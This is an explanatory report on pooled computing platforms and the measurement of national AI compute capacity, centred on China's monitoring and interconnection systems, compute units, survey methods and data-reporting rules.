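# Pooled compute platforms and the measurement of national AI compute capacity

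## What a pooled compute platform is and why countries count their computing capacity

A pooled compute platform links computing centres that have different owners or are in different places. The centres may belong to universities, cities, telephone companies or cloud firms. An operator can use the platform to list the centres, monitor how busy they are, send them work, or let outsiders use them. Several governments now build or sponsor such platforms for artificial intelligence, and some also publish the share of national capacity they cover. China's figure is the most explicit. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, reported for the People's Daily that one national monitoring system covered about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity. Such a percentage depends on the unit of capacity and on what a centre must do to count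 as part of the pool.

### AI compute and its units

AI compute is the hardware used to train and run AI models: specialised chips, the servers that hold them, and the networks between the servers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also included software in its definition in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), and conceded that AI compute is too complex to capture fully in any one unit. In practice, people count rated speed, which is the chip maker's figure for the most arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and one EFLOPS is 10^18, or 1,000 PFLOPS. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), equated one EFLOPS to roughly five Tianhe-2A supercomputers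 or two million ordinary laptops in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021).

A computer's speed is hard to interpret without knowing the number format. In FP32 the computer writes each number with 32 binary digits, and in FP16 it uses 16. The shorter numbers are less exact but exact enough for deep learning, and AI chips have special circuits that multiply them much faster. NVIDIA rates its H100, for some years the standard chip for large AI models, at 67 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 1,979 trillion in FP16. The FP16 rating applies when the chip uses sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the rating is half as high, at about 990 trillion operations per second, or roughly 1 PFLOPS.

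A server with eight H100s has a rated speed of about 8 PFLOPS in FP16 without sparsity. A cluster of 125 such servers has 1,000 chips and a rated speed of about 990 PFLOPS, just under 1 EFLOPS. The same cluster is rated at 67 PFLOPS in FP32 and nearly 2,000 PFLOPS in FP16 with sparsity, so the choice of number format and sparsity can change its stated capacity about thirtyfold.

Shenzhen's city plan for 2024–2025 set targets of 14 EFLOPS of general computing in FP32, 25 EFLOPS of AI computing in FP16 and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use. The plan states the number formats, which official documents do not always do. The three targets cannot be meaningfully added up to 41 EFLOPS, because EFLOPS in different formats are different units. Rated speed is also a maximum that real programs rarely approach.

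Countries own different chips, so analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same rated speed. The research group Epoch AI compares peak speeds in 8-bit formats for this purpose, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip, at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against about 1,980 trillion for the H100 without sparsity. A thousand 910Cs are therefore about 760 to 810 H100-equivalents. The 910C figure is partly a guess, because there is no published 8-bit rating for the chip and the three analysts doubled its 16-bit rating instead.

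H100-equivalents do not convert to PFLOPS at a fixed rate. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the American systems in the dataset add up to 850,000 H100-equivalents and 910 EFLOPS, or about 1.07 PFLOPS per equivalent. The Chinese systems add up to 110,000 H100-equivalents and 190 EFLOPS, or about 1.7 PFLOPS per equivalent, so China looks smaller in H100-equivalents than in 16-bit PFLOPS. The difference probably comes from the method, which divides each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip with no 8-bit mode therefore counts for only about half of what it would if both chips were compared at 16-bit.

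### Four degrees of pooling

The word "pooled" covers at least four arrangements. Listing means only that the platform records a centre's owner, location, chips and rated speed. Monitoring means that the centre's software sends readings to the platform, for instance on how many chips are busy. A centre is open to scheduling when its owner has agreed to let the platform place other people's jobs on some of the machines and the technical link for doing so works. Outside use begins when those jobs run.

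The totals can differ widely, as an invented region with three centres shows. A university has a 200 PFLOPS centre and has only filled in the platform's registration form. The city owns a 500 PFLOPS AI centre. It sends the platform readings from the centre, reserves 100 PFLOPS for municipal work and offers the other 400 to outside users. A cloud company has 1,300 PFLOPS, sends readings for all of it and offers 200. Over an average month, outside users' jobs occupy 150 PFLOPS at the city's centre and 30 PFLOPS at the company's.

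| Centre (PFLOPS, FP16) | Listed | Monitored | Open to scheduling | Used by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City | 500 | 500 | 400 | 150 |
| Cloud company | 1,300 | 1,300 | 200 | 30 |
| Region | 2,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 180 |

The region's officials could truthfully announce a pool of 2,000, 1,800, 600 or 180 PFLOPS, which are 100%, 90%, 30% and 9% of the region's capacity. The company affects these figures most because it supplies most of the listed and monitored capacity but very little of the capacity that outsiders use. The same is likely wherever large private owners join a platform mainly to report their capacity.

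China's 72% figure refers to monitoring, but some Chinese cities also publish targets for scheduling. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization aimed to have at least four facilities and more than 1,000 PFLOPS (FP16) open to scheduling through a city platform by the end of 2023. A draft plan from Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, made scheduled AI capacity a separate indicator, defined as the sum of the AI computing resources that the municipality's hub schedules centrally. It set targets of 30,000 PFLOPS for 2025 and 110,000 for 2027. The final plan, which Chongqing's municipal government office (2026) issued in June 2026, changed the 2027 target to 100,000 PFLOPS of capacity that *can* be scheduled, so capacity can count towards the target even if it runs no outside jobs.

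### Why governments pool

The plainest reason to pool computing capacity is that its ownership is scattered. In *Computing Power Service System of China and Its Development Path*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that supply and demand were mismatched, resources were unevenly distributed, and there were no common technical standards or channels for transferring capacity from those who had it to those who needed it. They recommended a sharing platform and a leasing system.

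A related complaint is that some machines sit idle while demand elsewhere goes unmet. In their *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (October 2023), MIIT and five other Chinese bodies ordered closer monitoring of rack occupancy (the share of a centre's installed racks that holds equipment) and tougher scrutiny of new projects wherever the local average was below 50%. Demand also varies by industry and time of day, so one owner's machines may be idle when another owner is short of capacity. Wang and Wu describe a platform in Hubei province on which the state-owned carrier China Mobile manages other owners' idle machines together with its own and offers the capacity to AI start-ups.

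About 80% of the Chinese data centres in use in 2023 were in or around the big-city provinces, according to the news site Huanqiu (2023), while the west had cheaper land and plentiful wind and solar power. Distance adds delay, so only some work can move west. The *Implementation Plan for Computing Hubs of the National Integrated Big Data Centre System*, in which the central government chose its computing hubs in 2021, gave the western hubs back-office processing, offline analysis and backup. It grouped AI inference, the running of finished models, with video calls and remote medicine as work that needs a network delay of no more than about 20 milliseconds each way. By early 2024, however, an official of the National Data Administration (NDA), the agency now in charge of the network, counted both training and inference among the jobs that could go west. The official still kept self-driving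 cars and securities trading close to their users, as reported in *Deepening the "East Data, West Computing" Project* (2024), an interview that a local government in Inner Mongolia reposted. Including inference considerably increases the work a national pool could move, because inference usually takes more computing over a model's life than training does.

The last reason is cost. In an OECD survey, 52% of respondents reported trouble getting enough AI compute, and 44% named cost as the main barrier, compared with 20% for expertise and 13% for availability. These percentages are rough because the survey had only 118 complete responses, from people who chose to answer an online questionnaire. Still, the importance of cost is consistent with the OECD's conclusion from research on large models that companies increasingly train them and universities increasingly cannot afford to.

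These problems do not all have the same remedy. A good list of centres may be enough for a laboratory that cannot find a suitable one. Filling idle machines requires scheduling, and moving work west also requires fast long-distance links. Even a perfectly run platform would leave prices high if it charged market rates. The remedy for high prices is a subsidy or free allocation, which pooling can at most help deliver. MIIT recognised this in its 2023 plan, which encouraged local governments to provide affordable compute to small firms and research institutes.

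### Why governments count

The first reason countries count their computing capacity is to plan. In its blueprint, the OECD asked governments how much AI compute their country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. Many had adopted national AI strategies without an answer to any of these questions. The OECD's best-known finding was that no country had "sufficient data" on its national AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it. The abstract on the OECD's web page for the blueprint omits the word "sufficient", which turns the finding into a claim that no country has any data.

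The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) put China's total computing capacity in 2020 at 135 EFLOPS, with AI chips supplying more than 40% of it, and ranked the provinces. For the worldwide totals in the same white paper, CAICT added up six years of server and chip shipments, multiplying each year's shipments by an average speed. This kind of estimate can be good enough to chart growth, but it cannot show a planner which machines are busy or who may use them.

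The blueprint divides a national compute plan into three dimensions. Capacity covers current and future supply and demand, and the continuing monitoring of both. Effectiveness is whether a country can use its machines, which depends on having engineers, suitable laws, research and development, and prices and usage rights that give people access. Resilience covers security, supply chains, energy and water use, and sovereignty, meaning whose law governs the machines and who owns them. A national total in EFLOPS measures only current supply, which is one part of capacity. A platform's share of that total shows how much of the supply the government can see.

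Even current supply is hard to measure. A government has to decide whether a foreign company's data centre on its soil counts as domestic, and how to treat capacity its own firms rent abroad. The same machine may train language models at some times and run climate simulations at others. Cloud companies often treat their capacity as a trade secret, and many owners do not measure theirs. Only 27% of the OECD's respondents did so regularly, and 31% had no metrics at all. The OECD also warned that totals can mislead, because ten supercomputers with the combined speed of one large machine cannot do the large machine's work. It has since begun counting the cloud regions where big providers offer AI chips, which outsiders can observe.

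Chinese sources openly give comparison with other countries as a motive for counting computing capacity. CAICT called computing power "a new focus of global strategic competition", and the official *Digital China Development Report (2023)* put the country's total at 230 EFLOPS, second in the world. When MIIT ranked China second to the United States with 197 EFLOPS, it gave no American figure for comparison, as the South China Morning Post noted in *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. The newspaper dated the 197 EFLOPS total to 2022, but Huanqiu, also citing MIIT, gave 180 EFLOPS for that year.

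The last reason to count computing capacity is oversight. A ministry that wants to stop a district from building another data centre while its existing ones are half empty must first know how much they are used. Deng Qing, who works on the national monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told Wang and Wu that the system is the "eyes" of the network and a precondition for scheduling. The system is equally useful to officials who set capacity targets, because they need a count to check whether the targets have been met.

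### From shared supercomputers to a national network

Researchers shared expensive computers long before the current demand for AI. France created a national body in 2007 to provide supercomputing to its scientists, and Slovenia runs a national network of university and research clusters. In 2018, European countries set up a joint undertaking to buy and share large machines. These arrangements pool publicly funded equipment, mostly for science.

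China's project grew out of a different problem, where to put data centres. Following guidance from 2020, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and three other bodies issued the hub plan in May 2021. The plan launched "East Data, West Computing", the policy of sending data from the crowded east to computing centres in the west. It named eight hubs. Four are regions with many users: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have surplus energy. The plan was mainly about buildings, power and cables, but it already called for a "resource pool" across industries, regions and levels of government. The hubs and ten data-centre clusters inside them were approved in February 2022, which China Telecom's cloud division (2022)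 took as the project's full launch.

In December 2023, five agencies, including the newly founded NDA, ordered a national integrated computing network. They required the hubs to account for more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). An NDA official described the network as infrastructure for scheduling all kinds of computing across the country, "at a high proportion" and on a large scale, through a system linking regional, provincial and city platforms. The order shifted the emphasis from where computing centres are located to who can assign work to them.

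Construction has followed the plan, and according to Wang and Wu, the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026. But the eastern regions that use the computing are hubs too, so this figure doesn't show how much computing has moved west.

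## How computing centres are connected to China's national platforms

On 28 August 2026, MIIT named 17 provinces that will build "regional nodes" for connecting computing centres. The same day, the NDA announced that more than 20 organisations had joined a separate trial platform, including the National Supercomputing Internet, which is itself a national system. Two weeks later, MIIT reported that another system, the China Computing Power Platform, had reached all 31 provinces, municipalities and autonomous regions of mainland China. These systems have different operators and purposes, and a centre can belong to one, several or none of them, though news reports tend to describe them as a single national computing network.

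### Four systems and who runs them

The 72% figure comes from the NDA's monitoring and dispatch trial platform, whose monitoring system is at Pengcheng Laboratory. Wang and Wu reported that it covers the ten data-centre clusters inside the eight hubs and some regions outside them. Yicai's *More Than 20 Scheduling Bodies Join the National Integrated Computing Network* (2026) reports that it monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS in FP16 by late August. The organisations that joined that month are scheduling bodies, which arrange where computing jobs run. They strengthen the dispatch side of a platform best known for monitoring, but Yicai gave no figure for how much of the monitored capacity they can send jobs to.

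MIIT directs the China Computing Power Platform, with CAICT's support. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) describes it as jointly created by central and local governments, state-owned enterprises and private capital. It combines a monitoring system, which receives data from provincial platforms, with an online shop called the "computing supermarket". In July 2025 the platform had just over 1,000 registered corporate users and about 100 suppliers. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 users, more than 200 suppliers and about 2,000 products, according to *China Achieves Integrated Monitoring of Computing Power* (Lin, 2026).

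Monitoring expanded faster than planned. Ten provinces had connected by August 2025, when the plan was to reach 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028. In January 2026 MIIT moved the deadline for automated monitoring of all 31 forward to the end of 2026, as Li (2026) reported in the Securities Daily, and the last provinces had joined by September. But each province joins by linking its own platform, so a centre that does not report to its provincial platform does not appear on the national one. Lin lists implementing integrated scheduling among the next steps, which suggests that the national platform still does much more monitoring than scheduling.

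The National Supercomputing Internet is the closest of the four to an ordinary computing service. The Ministry of Science and Technology launched it in 2023 to link supercomputing centres and open them to more users. These include a small weather-forecasting company in Beijing and a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs and needs both physical simulation and large AI models, according to Huanqiu. The service's core site, also in Zhengzhou, began trial operation in February 2026 with more than 30,000 Chinese-made AI chips and had 60,000 by mid-April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reported that the server maker Sugon announced the expansion. By August the whole service offered 250,000 GPU cards and 3.5 million processor cores,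 according to TMTPost's *National Supercomputing Internet Joins the National Data Administration's Trial Platform* (2026). If that total includes the core site, about a quarter of the cards are there.

MIIT's interconnection nodes are the least finished of the four systems. They are meant to fix a problem that earlier pooling created. Local governments had each built a scheduling platform with its own interfaces, and the big telephone companies had each built a national one for their own and some outside capacity. The *Research Report on the Architecture of the Computing Internet* (CAICT, 2026) calls the local platforms "blocks" and the telephone companies' platforms "strips". CAICT counted more than 7,000 owners and operators of computing in China, whose technical systems and interfaces differ.

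The design is called "1+M+N". The "1" is a national node that issues identifiers and monitors the system, and it is already running. The "M" are regional nodes, each serving a province, and the "N" are industry nodes, which large companies run for one sector, such as electricity.

### Which provinces have a node

Zhang (2026), in *Shaanxi Wins a "New Computing Licence"*, explains that hubs and regional nodes belong to different systems. Hubs are locations for data centres, while a regional node is a service platform through which users can find, compare and hire a province's computing, wherever it is housed. Gansu has both, while neighbouring Shaanxi has only a node. Six of the 17 provinces with nodes lie outside the hubs: Fujian, Heilongjiang, Hubei, Liaoning, Shaanxi and Shanxi.

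The list of nodes also differs from the list of provinces on the China Computing Power Platform, which by now includes all of them:

| | Regional node approved | No regional node |
|---|---|---|
| On the China Computing Power Platform by August 2025 | Liaoning, Ningxia, Shanghai, Shanxi, Zhejiang | Henan, Jiangsu, Qinghai, Shandong, Xinjiang |
| Joined between then and September 2026 | Beijing, Chongqing, Fujian, Gansu, Guangdong, Guizhou, Hebei, Heilongjiang, Hubei, Inner Mongolia, Shaanxi, Sichuan | Anhui, Guangxi, Hainan, Hunan, Jiangxi, Jilin, Tianjin, Tibet, Yunnan |

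Five of the ten provinces that were earliest on MIIT's monitoring platform have no node, including Jiangsu and Shandong, two of the largest provincial economies. MIIT chose the 17 nodes from applications after an expert review, so a province may be missing because its application failed or because it did not apply.

Approval of a regional node is permission to build it. According to the Hubei Daily's *Hubei Builds an "Interchange" for National Computing Interconnection* (2026), the central government had not yet issued detailed operating rules or supporting policies for regional nodes in mid-October. An industry insider told the newspaper that provinces should use the time to prepare. Hubei's existing platform had broadly agreed to cooperate with Jiangxi, Hunan and Henan, none of which has a node, and had signed agreements with six of the eight hubs. These agreements are between operators,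 and the newspaper did not report how many jobs had crossed provincial borders under them.

The industry nodes followed in November. More than 400 companies had applied in 245 consortia, and MIIT picked 38 of the consortia to develop nodes (Zhu and Li, 2026, *List of National Computing Interconnection Industry Nodes Published*). The power-grid node belongs to China Southern Power Grid, China Telecom and the State Power Investment Corporation, which plan to finish it in 2027. Other nodes are further along. A company in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing, won the node for aerospace information services with a platform that already links 54 pools of computing in 20 provinces (Mi, 2026, *Three Hebei Industry Nodes Selected*). The list of nodes is much broader than CAICT had expected. It had thought the first industry nodes would serve telephone and cloud companies with nationwide capacity,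 but one of Hebei's three nodes is for managing reservoirs.

### The path of one centre through a node

Guoxin No. 1 is an AI computing centre in Zhuxi, a mountain county in Hubei. Its general manager, Lü Xiaochen, told the Hubei Daily that customers used to be hard to win and that the regional node should make the centre easier to find. MIIT's *Construction Plan for National Computing Interconnection Nodes* (2026) sets out what a centre like this has to do, and which parts of the node it deals with. A regional node has six core systems:

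| System | What it does | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Service centre | Public portal for registration, trading and job requests | Companies |
| Identifier management | Issues compute identifiers and looks them up | Communications regulator |
| Resource aggregation | Links suppliers' machines to the node through a standard interface | Companies |
| Selection | Searches for and recommends machines and network routes | Companies |
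| Operation monitoring | Collects data on machines, platforms, scheduling and applications | Communications regulator |
| Security | Scans for weaknesses and assesses risks | Not specified |

A computing centre first registers with the service centre, which certifies it as a supplier. According to CAICT, registration should establish that the resource is real, fully described and not already registered. The supplier gives the resource's type, performance, location and service status.

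Next, the identifier system gives the resource a compute identifier, a unique code that works a little like an internet address. The *Action Plan for Computing Interconnection* (2025), the MIIT plan underlying the nodes, bases the code on the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. Looking up an identifier can narrow the location from a city to a data centre zone, a server and a single chip. Users can also state what kind of computing they need and where, and the system returns the matching identifiers.

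One centre can have many identifiers. By December 2025 the national node had collected 1.02 million identifiers from 136 suppliers, an average of 7,500 each, so counting identifiers does not give the number of centres. The 136 suppliers were under 2% of the 7,000 owners and operators that CAICT counted, but together they had 117 EFLOPS, so some of them were large.

The supplier then files the identifier with the national node, and the regional node adds it to its own library. In the plan's terms, the resource has now "entered the network and the market", but it is only listed, and outside jobs cannot reach it yet.

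For that, the aggregation system has to connect to the centre through a standard interface. CAICT distinguishes several levels of control that an owner can hand over at this stage, from managing a service or a whole cluster down to controlling bare machines. A centre can therefore count as connected whether it has given the platform broad control of its machines or very little.

Suppose a design company in Wuhan needs 64 AI chips for a week. It sends a request to the service centre, which searches the aggregation system for suitable machines and the selection system for network routes. Network companies can open dedicated lines in the selection system, so a search result can include both a cluster in Zhuxi and a fast connection to it.

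The plan describes matching only as far as this search. Resale and scheduling companies then get the job onto the machines, and they must register with the service centre and qualify before they may trade. CAICT describes the remaining work as sending the program and its data to the chosen centre, running the job there and returning the result. A node can therefore meet all the plan's requirements at this stage without moving or running the job, which is the hardest part.

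The monitoring system takes readings from machines, trading platforms, scheduling services and applications, partly through gateways tied to the identifiers. The node passes the results to the national node, so MIIT can follow a resource from registration to sale and use.

### Companies run the market and regulators watch it

The plan splits the work between companies and the provincial communications administrations, which are MIIT's local telecoms regulators. Together with the provincial industry departments, the administrations organise companies to build the service centre, the aggregation system and the selection system. The administrations build the identifier and monitoring systems themselves, which the plan calls supervision. Companies therefore handle customers and trades, while the regulators decide what gets an identifier and receive the data on what happens afterwards. An industry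 node has no identifier or monitoring system of its own. Companies build its other four systems, connect it to a regional node and accept local supervision there.

*Shaanxi Selected for a National Computing Interconnection Node* (Liu, 2026) reports that the province's communications administration applied for the node. A state-owned data group, China Telecom's local branch, a cloud-data company and the provincial industry department will build it, so the builders include a government department as well as companies. In Gansu, the builders are the local companies of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, according to the Gansu Daily's *Gansu Approved to Build a National Computing Interconnection Node* (2026). Guizhou added its power-grid company to the same three, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026), an official notice whose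 title calls the nodes "hubs".

The three telephone companies also sell computing, and the construction plan lists node operators among the businesses that may resell and schedule it. A telephone company could therefore run the search that ranks suppliers while competing with them for the same customer. CAICT says interconnection platforms exist to provide a public service, and the regulator's monitoring might reveal favouritism. But the construction plan has no rule separating the two roles, so an independent centre such as the one in Zhuxi has to rely on the search being fair. The missing operating rules could settle this.

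### The targets for 2026 and 2028

The 2025 action plan called for China to have a fairly complete system of standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, with national, regional and industry platforms in place and the public computing of its leading computing companies connected. The plan expects standardised connection of public computing to be basically complete nationwide by 2028, when users should be able to find capacity in real time and obtain it on demand through what the plan calls a computing internet. MIIT's communications bureau, in *Raising the Efficiency and Service Level of China's Public Computing* (2025), summed up the goal as making computing easy to find, call on and use.

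With less than a month of 2026 left, the identifiers exist and the national node works. The platform target looks harder to meet in full, because MIIT approved the regional nodes only in late August and named the industry nodes in November, and the power-grid node's schedule runs into 2027. Officials could still declare success by counting platforms that existed before their operators were chosen to run a node, like the one in Xiong'an. The plan permits this because it calls only for the platforms to be built, and doesn't specify how many centres or how much capacity they must connect.

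Both deadlines apply to "public" computing, a term that neither the plan nor the bureau's explanation defines. It probably means capacity offered to outside customers, as in "public cloud". It probably doesn't mean state-owned capacity, because the plan refers to leading companies' public computing and calls for cloud providers to take part. If so, the plan covers computing that a company rents out, but not a cluster it uses only to train its own models. MIIT could then reach its 2028 target without connecting any of the clusters that technology companies reserve for their own use.

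The boundary may be hard to apply in practice. A cloud company can rent out a cluster one month and reserve it for its own researchers the next. If it registers the cluster while renting it out, the identifier could remain after the cluster is no longer for rent. CAICT's figure of 1.02 million covers all identifiers, and the report does not give the number for available resources.

### Clusters that large companies keep for themselves

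The NDA and MIIT announcements do not show whether companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance report their in-house clusters to any of the national platforms, because neither body breaks down its connected capacity by owner.

There are some signs that MIIT wants to monitor machines that companies never rent out. Its January 2026 order on automated monitoring covers "key computing companies" as well as the 31 provinces, as Li reported. That wording is not limited to public computing, so it could include such machines. But when MIIT announced in September that monitoring was complete, the reports by Lin and Xinhua described only the provinces, so it is unclear how far the monitoring of companies has progressed.

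Large companies take part in MIIT's programmes as sellers. Alibaba Cloud and the AI company SenseTime attended the launch of a list of low-cost computing services for small firms, according to TMTPost's *First List of Affordable Computing Services for Small Firms Released* (2026). Their attendance is evidence about what they offer customers but not about the machines they keep.

The NDA's 72% figure gives only a weak limit. If in-house clusters made up more than 28% of the national total, some of them would have to be in the monitored 72%. This holds only if the national total includes in-house clusters, which is unclear from the announcement.

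### Duplicate work and inconsistent figures

The systems overlap in purpose and in the machines they cover. The NDA and MIIT each run a system for monitoring the country's computing, and both trace their work to the same 2023 order for a national network. At the end of August, MIIT encouraged AI service companies to connect to the hubs, the interconnection nodes and the China Computing Power Platform, naming each separately, according to Yicai's report on the notice (2026).

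Shanghai, for example, has a monitoring and dispatch platform and an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta. In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration (2026) issued a joint call for partners in both. A supplier fills in one form and promises to connect its machines and report their type and scale. In September, the two authorities published a single list of 38 partners, 12 of them suppliers, according to TMTPost's *Shanghai Announces Its First Computing Ecosystem Partners* (2026).

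So Shanghai has removed the duplicate application, but the call does not specify whether one technical connection and one data stream will serve both platforms, and it lists a separate telephone number for each. Shanghai's data also go to the China Computing Power Platform, which the city joined in 2025. A supplier there may have to prepare similar figures two or three times, but nobody appears to have measured the extra work.

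MIIT's remedy is to bring existing platforms up to one standard. Its action plan lists the National Supercomputing Internet, local scheduling platforms and company platforms as candidates for an upgrade, and CAICT accepts an upgraded platform in place of a new one. The NDA is instead inviting scheduling bodies to join its own platform. The National Supercomputing Internet is now part of both efforts. Its tasks on the NDA's platform include connecting its operations to the monitoring system and helping to write technical standards. If MIIT's and the NDA's standards diverge, it will have to satisfy both.

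The systems' totals can't safely be added together because the same chips may be counted more than once. Three systems could each correctly count the 60,000 chips in Zhengzhou: the National Supercomputing Internet, which they belong to; the NDA's platform, which the National Supercomputing Internet has joined; and the China Computing Power Platform, which Henan, the province where they are located, reports to. The Xiong'an company's 54 pools could also lead to double counting between provinces, because a pool in Guizhou could appear both in Guizhou's node and in an industry node run from Hebei.

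Confusing one system with another is just as misleading. The national node had 117 EFLOPS connected in December 2025, and the NDA's platform was monitoring 1,370 EFLOPS by the following spring, nearly twelve times as much. The figures differ because the first covers suppliers whose resources reach the national node through identifiers, while the second covers whatever the NDA can monitor in the clusters and some other regions.

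Some official figures are hard to reconcile even within one system. CAICT, citing the NDA, put the eight hubs' total computing in early 2025 at 215.5 EFLOPS, of which 80.8%, or about 174 EFLOPS, was AI computing. A year later the hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing, or at least 1,500 EFLOPS, given the national total of 1,880 reported by Huanqiu. That is more than an eightfold rise in a year, while the national total grew about 2.4 times between June 2025 and March 2026. The early figure may be in FP32 or use a narrower definition of a hub's capacity. Construction is unlikely to explain the difference, and overlapping platforms probably don't either, since both hub figures appear to come from the NDA and the planning commission that oversees it.

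## What each centre reports and how the data are checked

China's official figures for computing capacity come from the companies that run the machines. Some fill in government survey forms, and others run software that sends figures to a platform. Surveys can cover companies not connected to any platform, but their results soon go out of date. Automatic reports can track a centre daily, as long as it is connected and sends correct figures.

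### Two surveys in four months

MIIT's 2024 register covered computing centres with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, a threshold of 250 kilowatts. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a centre with nearly 200 H100s, rated at almost 200 PFLOPS in FP16, could be too small for the register. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025), in its *Notice on the 2024 Survey of Computing Resources*, gave local companies one week in January 2025 to enter each centre separately in the China Computing Power Platform's online register.

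The National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT and the NDA then ordered a joint national survey, in which companies described their centres as they stood at midnight on 31 March 2025. According to Shanghai's notice (April 2025), the survey covered general-purpose and AI computing, including centres that companies were still building or only planning. Companies had to state their investment, computing capacity, number of chips, the share that were Chinese-made, number of standard racks and rack occupancy. They also had to answer questions on energy efficiency and green power.

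The chip count gives officials a rough check on the stated capacity. If a centre reports 1,000 chips and 10,000 PFLOPS in FP16, each chip would have to be about ten times as fast as an H100. Officials who received only the total would have no reason to question it.

Shanghai issued its notice on 17 April and required answers by 22 April, as two stamped paper copies and a file on a USB stick. Companies could not normally change their answers afterwards. This rule makes it harder to adjust figures once the results are known, but it also leaves honest mistakes in the data, and five days is a short time for a company with many centres. The two surveys also differ in scope. Shanghai's notice on the joint survey sets no minimum size and includes planned centres, so that survey's results may not match the register's even if every company answered both correctly.

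Surveys also go out of date quickly when capacity is growing fast. In September 2026, China Central Television's report on the MIIT platform gave national AI capacity as 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, up 177% in a year. A perfect survey in June 2025 would have counted only about 36% of that capacity.

### The January 2026 order on automatic reporting

China Electronics News (2026), a newspaper that MIIT oversees, described the aim of the ministry's January order as "one ledger" for the country's computing resources. After earlier trials, the provinces and key computing companies were to join through the China Computing Power Platform in two batches by the end of 2026. The order also called for a system to check data quality and for better analysis of the results.

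MIIT had good reason to want this. In September, Xinhua reported that all 31 provinces had connected, and it listed unclear basic figures and slow monitoring among the problems the industry had faced. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said the new system made it possible to establish how much computing the country has and to track how it is running. China Central Television reported that MIIT's five-year plan for the communications industry still calls for "deepening" automatic monitoring, so the ministry evidently sees more work to do.

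The national platform probably receives summaries or infrequent readings from each chip, while the details stay with centres and local platforms. According to Xinhua, the platform has accumulated billions of monitoring records. One reading a minute from only 10,000 chips would produce more than 5 billion records in a year, and China has well over a million AI chips.

A draft standard from an e-commerce association in Guangxi (April 2026) describes one way to build such a chain. A centre's monitoring software reads the load on its chips at least once a minute. The local platform converts the readings to common units, removes duplicates, checks for abnormal values and passes the data to a higher-level platform. For collecting readings from machines owned by others, the draft recommends existing interfaces over new software, which could disturb the owner's work. The draft cites MIIT's order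 but is weak evidence of official practice, because it is only a discussion paper and its English title, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", seems to be left over from another document.

### What a centre in Xiamen reports

Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, has published much more concrete technical instructions. The *Unified Interface Document* for its computing scheduling platform (November 2025) specifies the data that each centre must send and includes a sample program for sending them. Centres report most of the data daily.

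| Subject | What the centre reports |
|---|---|
| Servers | Processors, memory and the pool each server belongs to |
| AI cards | An identifier for every card, with its maker, model and rated speed |
| Customers | Name, official registration number and industry |
| Leased capacity | Each customer's daily total, with separate figures for Chinese-made and Nvidia capacity |
| Sales | Capacity sold and unsold, number of customers and new customers that month |
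| Load | Each customer's use of chips, chip memory, processors, storage and network, for every hour of the day |
| Contracts | Customer, price, dates and purpose, with related files |

This is far more than a centre needs to report for a national capacity total. Xiamen's platform can receive data showing that a named company leased 100 PFLOPS on a given day, 60 on Chinese chips and 40 on Nvidia chips, and that the company's chips were 85% busy at nine in the morning. But Xiamen is one city, and its document does not specify which of these data go on to Fujian province or to MIIT, so the document is not evidence that the national platforms hold customers' names or contracts.

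When a card's rated speed is a range, the centre must enter the maximum in its capacity figures. For example, 1,000 cards each rated at 200 to 280 trillion operations per second count as 280 PFLOPS rather than 200. Every centre in Xiamen follows this rule, so it need not distort comparisons between them. But it raises the city's total, and a city that used the minimum or the midpoint would appear to have less capacity with the same machines.

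The form also has no field for the number format, so a centre enters a speed in trillions of operations per second without stating whether it is for FP16, FP32 or an 8-bit format. The document itself lists Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo card at 280 in the instructions and 200 in the sample program. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how easily two centres could enter different speeds for the same card. The city could largely remove the problem by publishing one FP16 rating for each card model and calculating capacity from the number of cards.

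The resource pool type is fixed as "public" in every report. The document does not explain this label, but it has no option for a private pool. This fits MIIT's focus on public computing and suggests that Xiamen designed the interface for centres that rent out machines rather than for a technology company's in-house cluster.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

A centre's racks can be full and its capacity fully leased while its chips are idle. Rack occupancy is the share of racks that are filled. The allocation rate is the share of capacity that customers have leased or the owner has assigned to users, whether or not they are using it. Chip utilisation is how busy the chips are, as measured on the machines.

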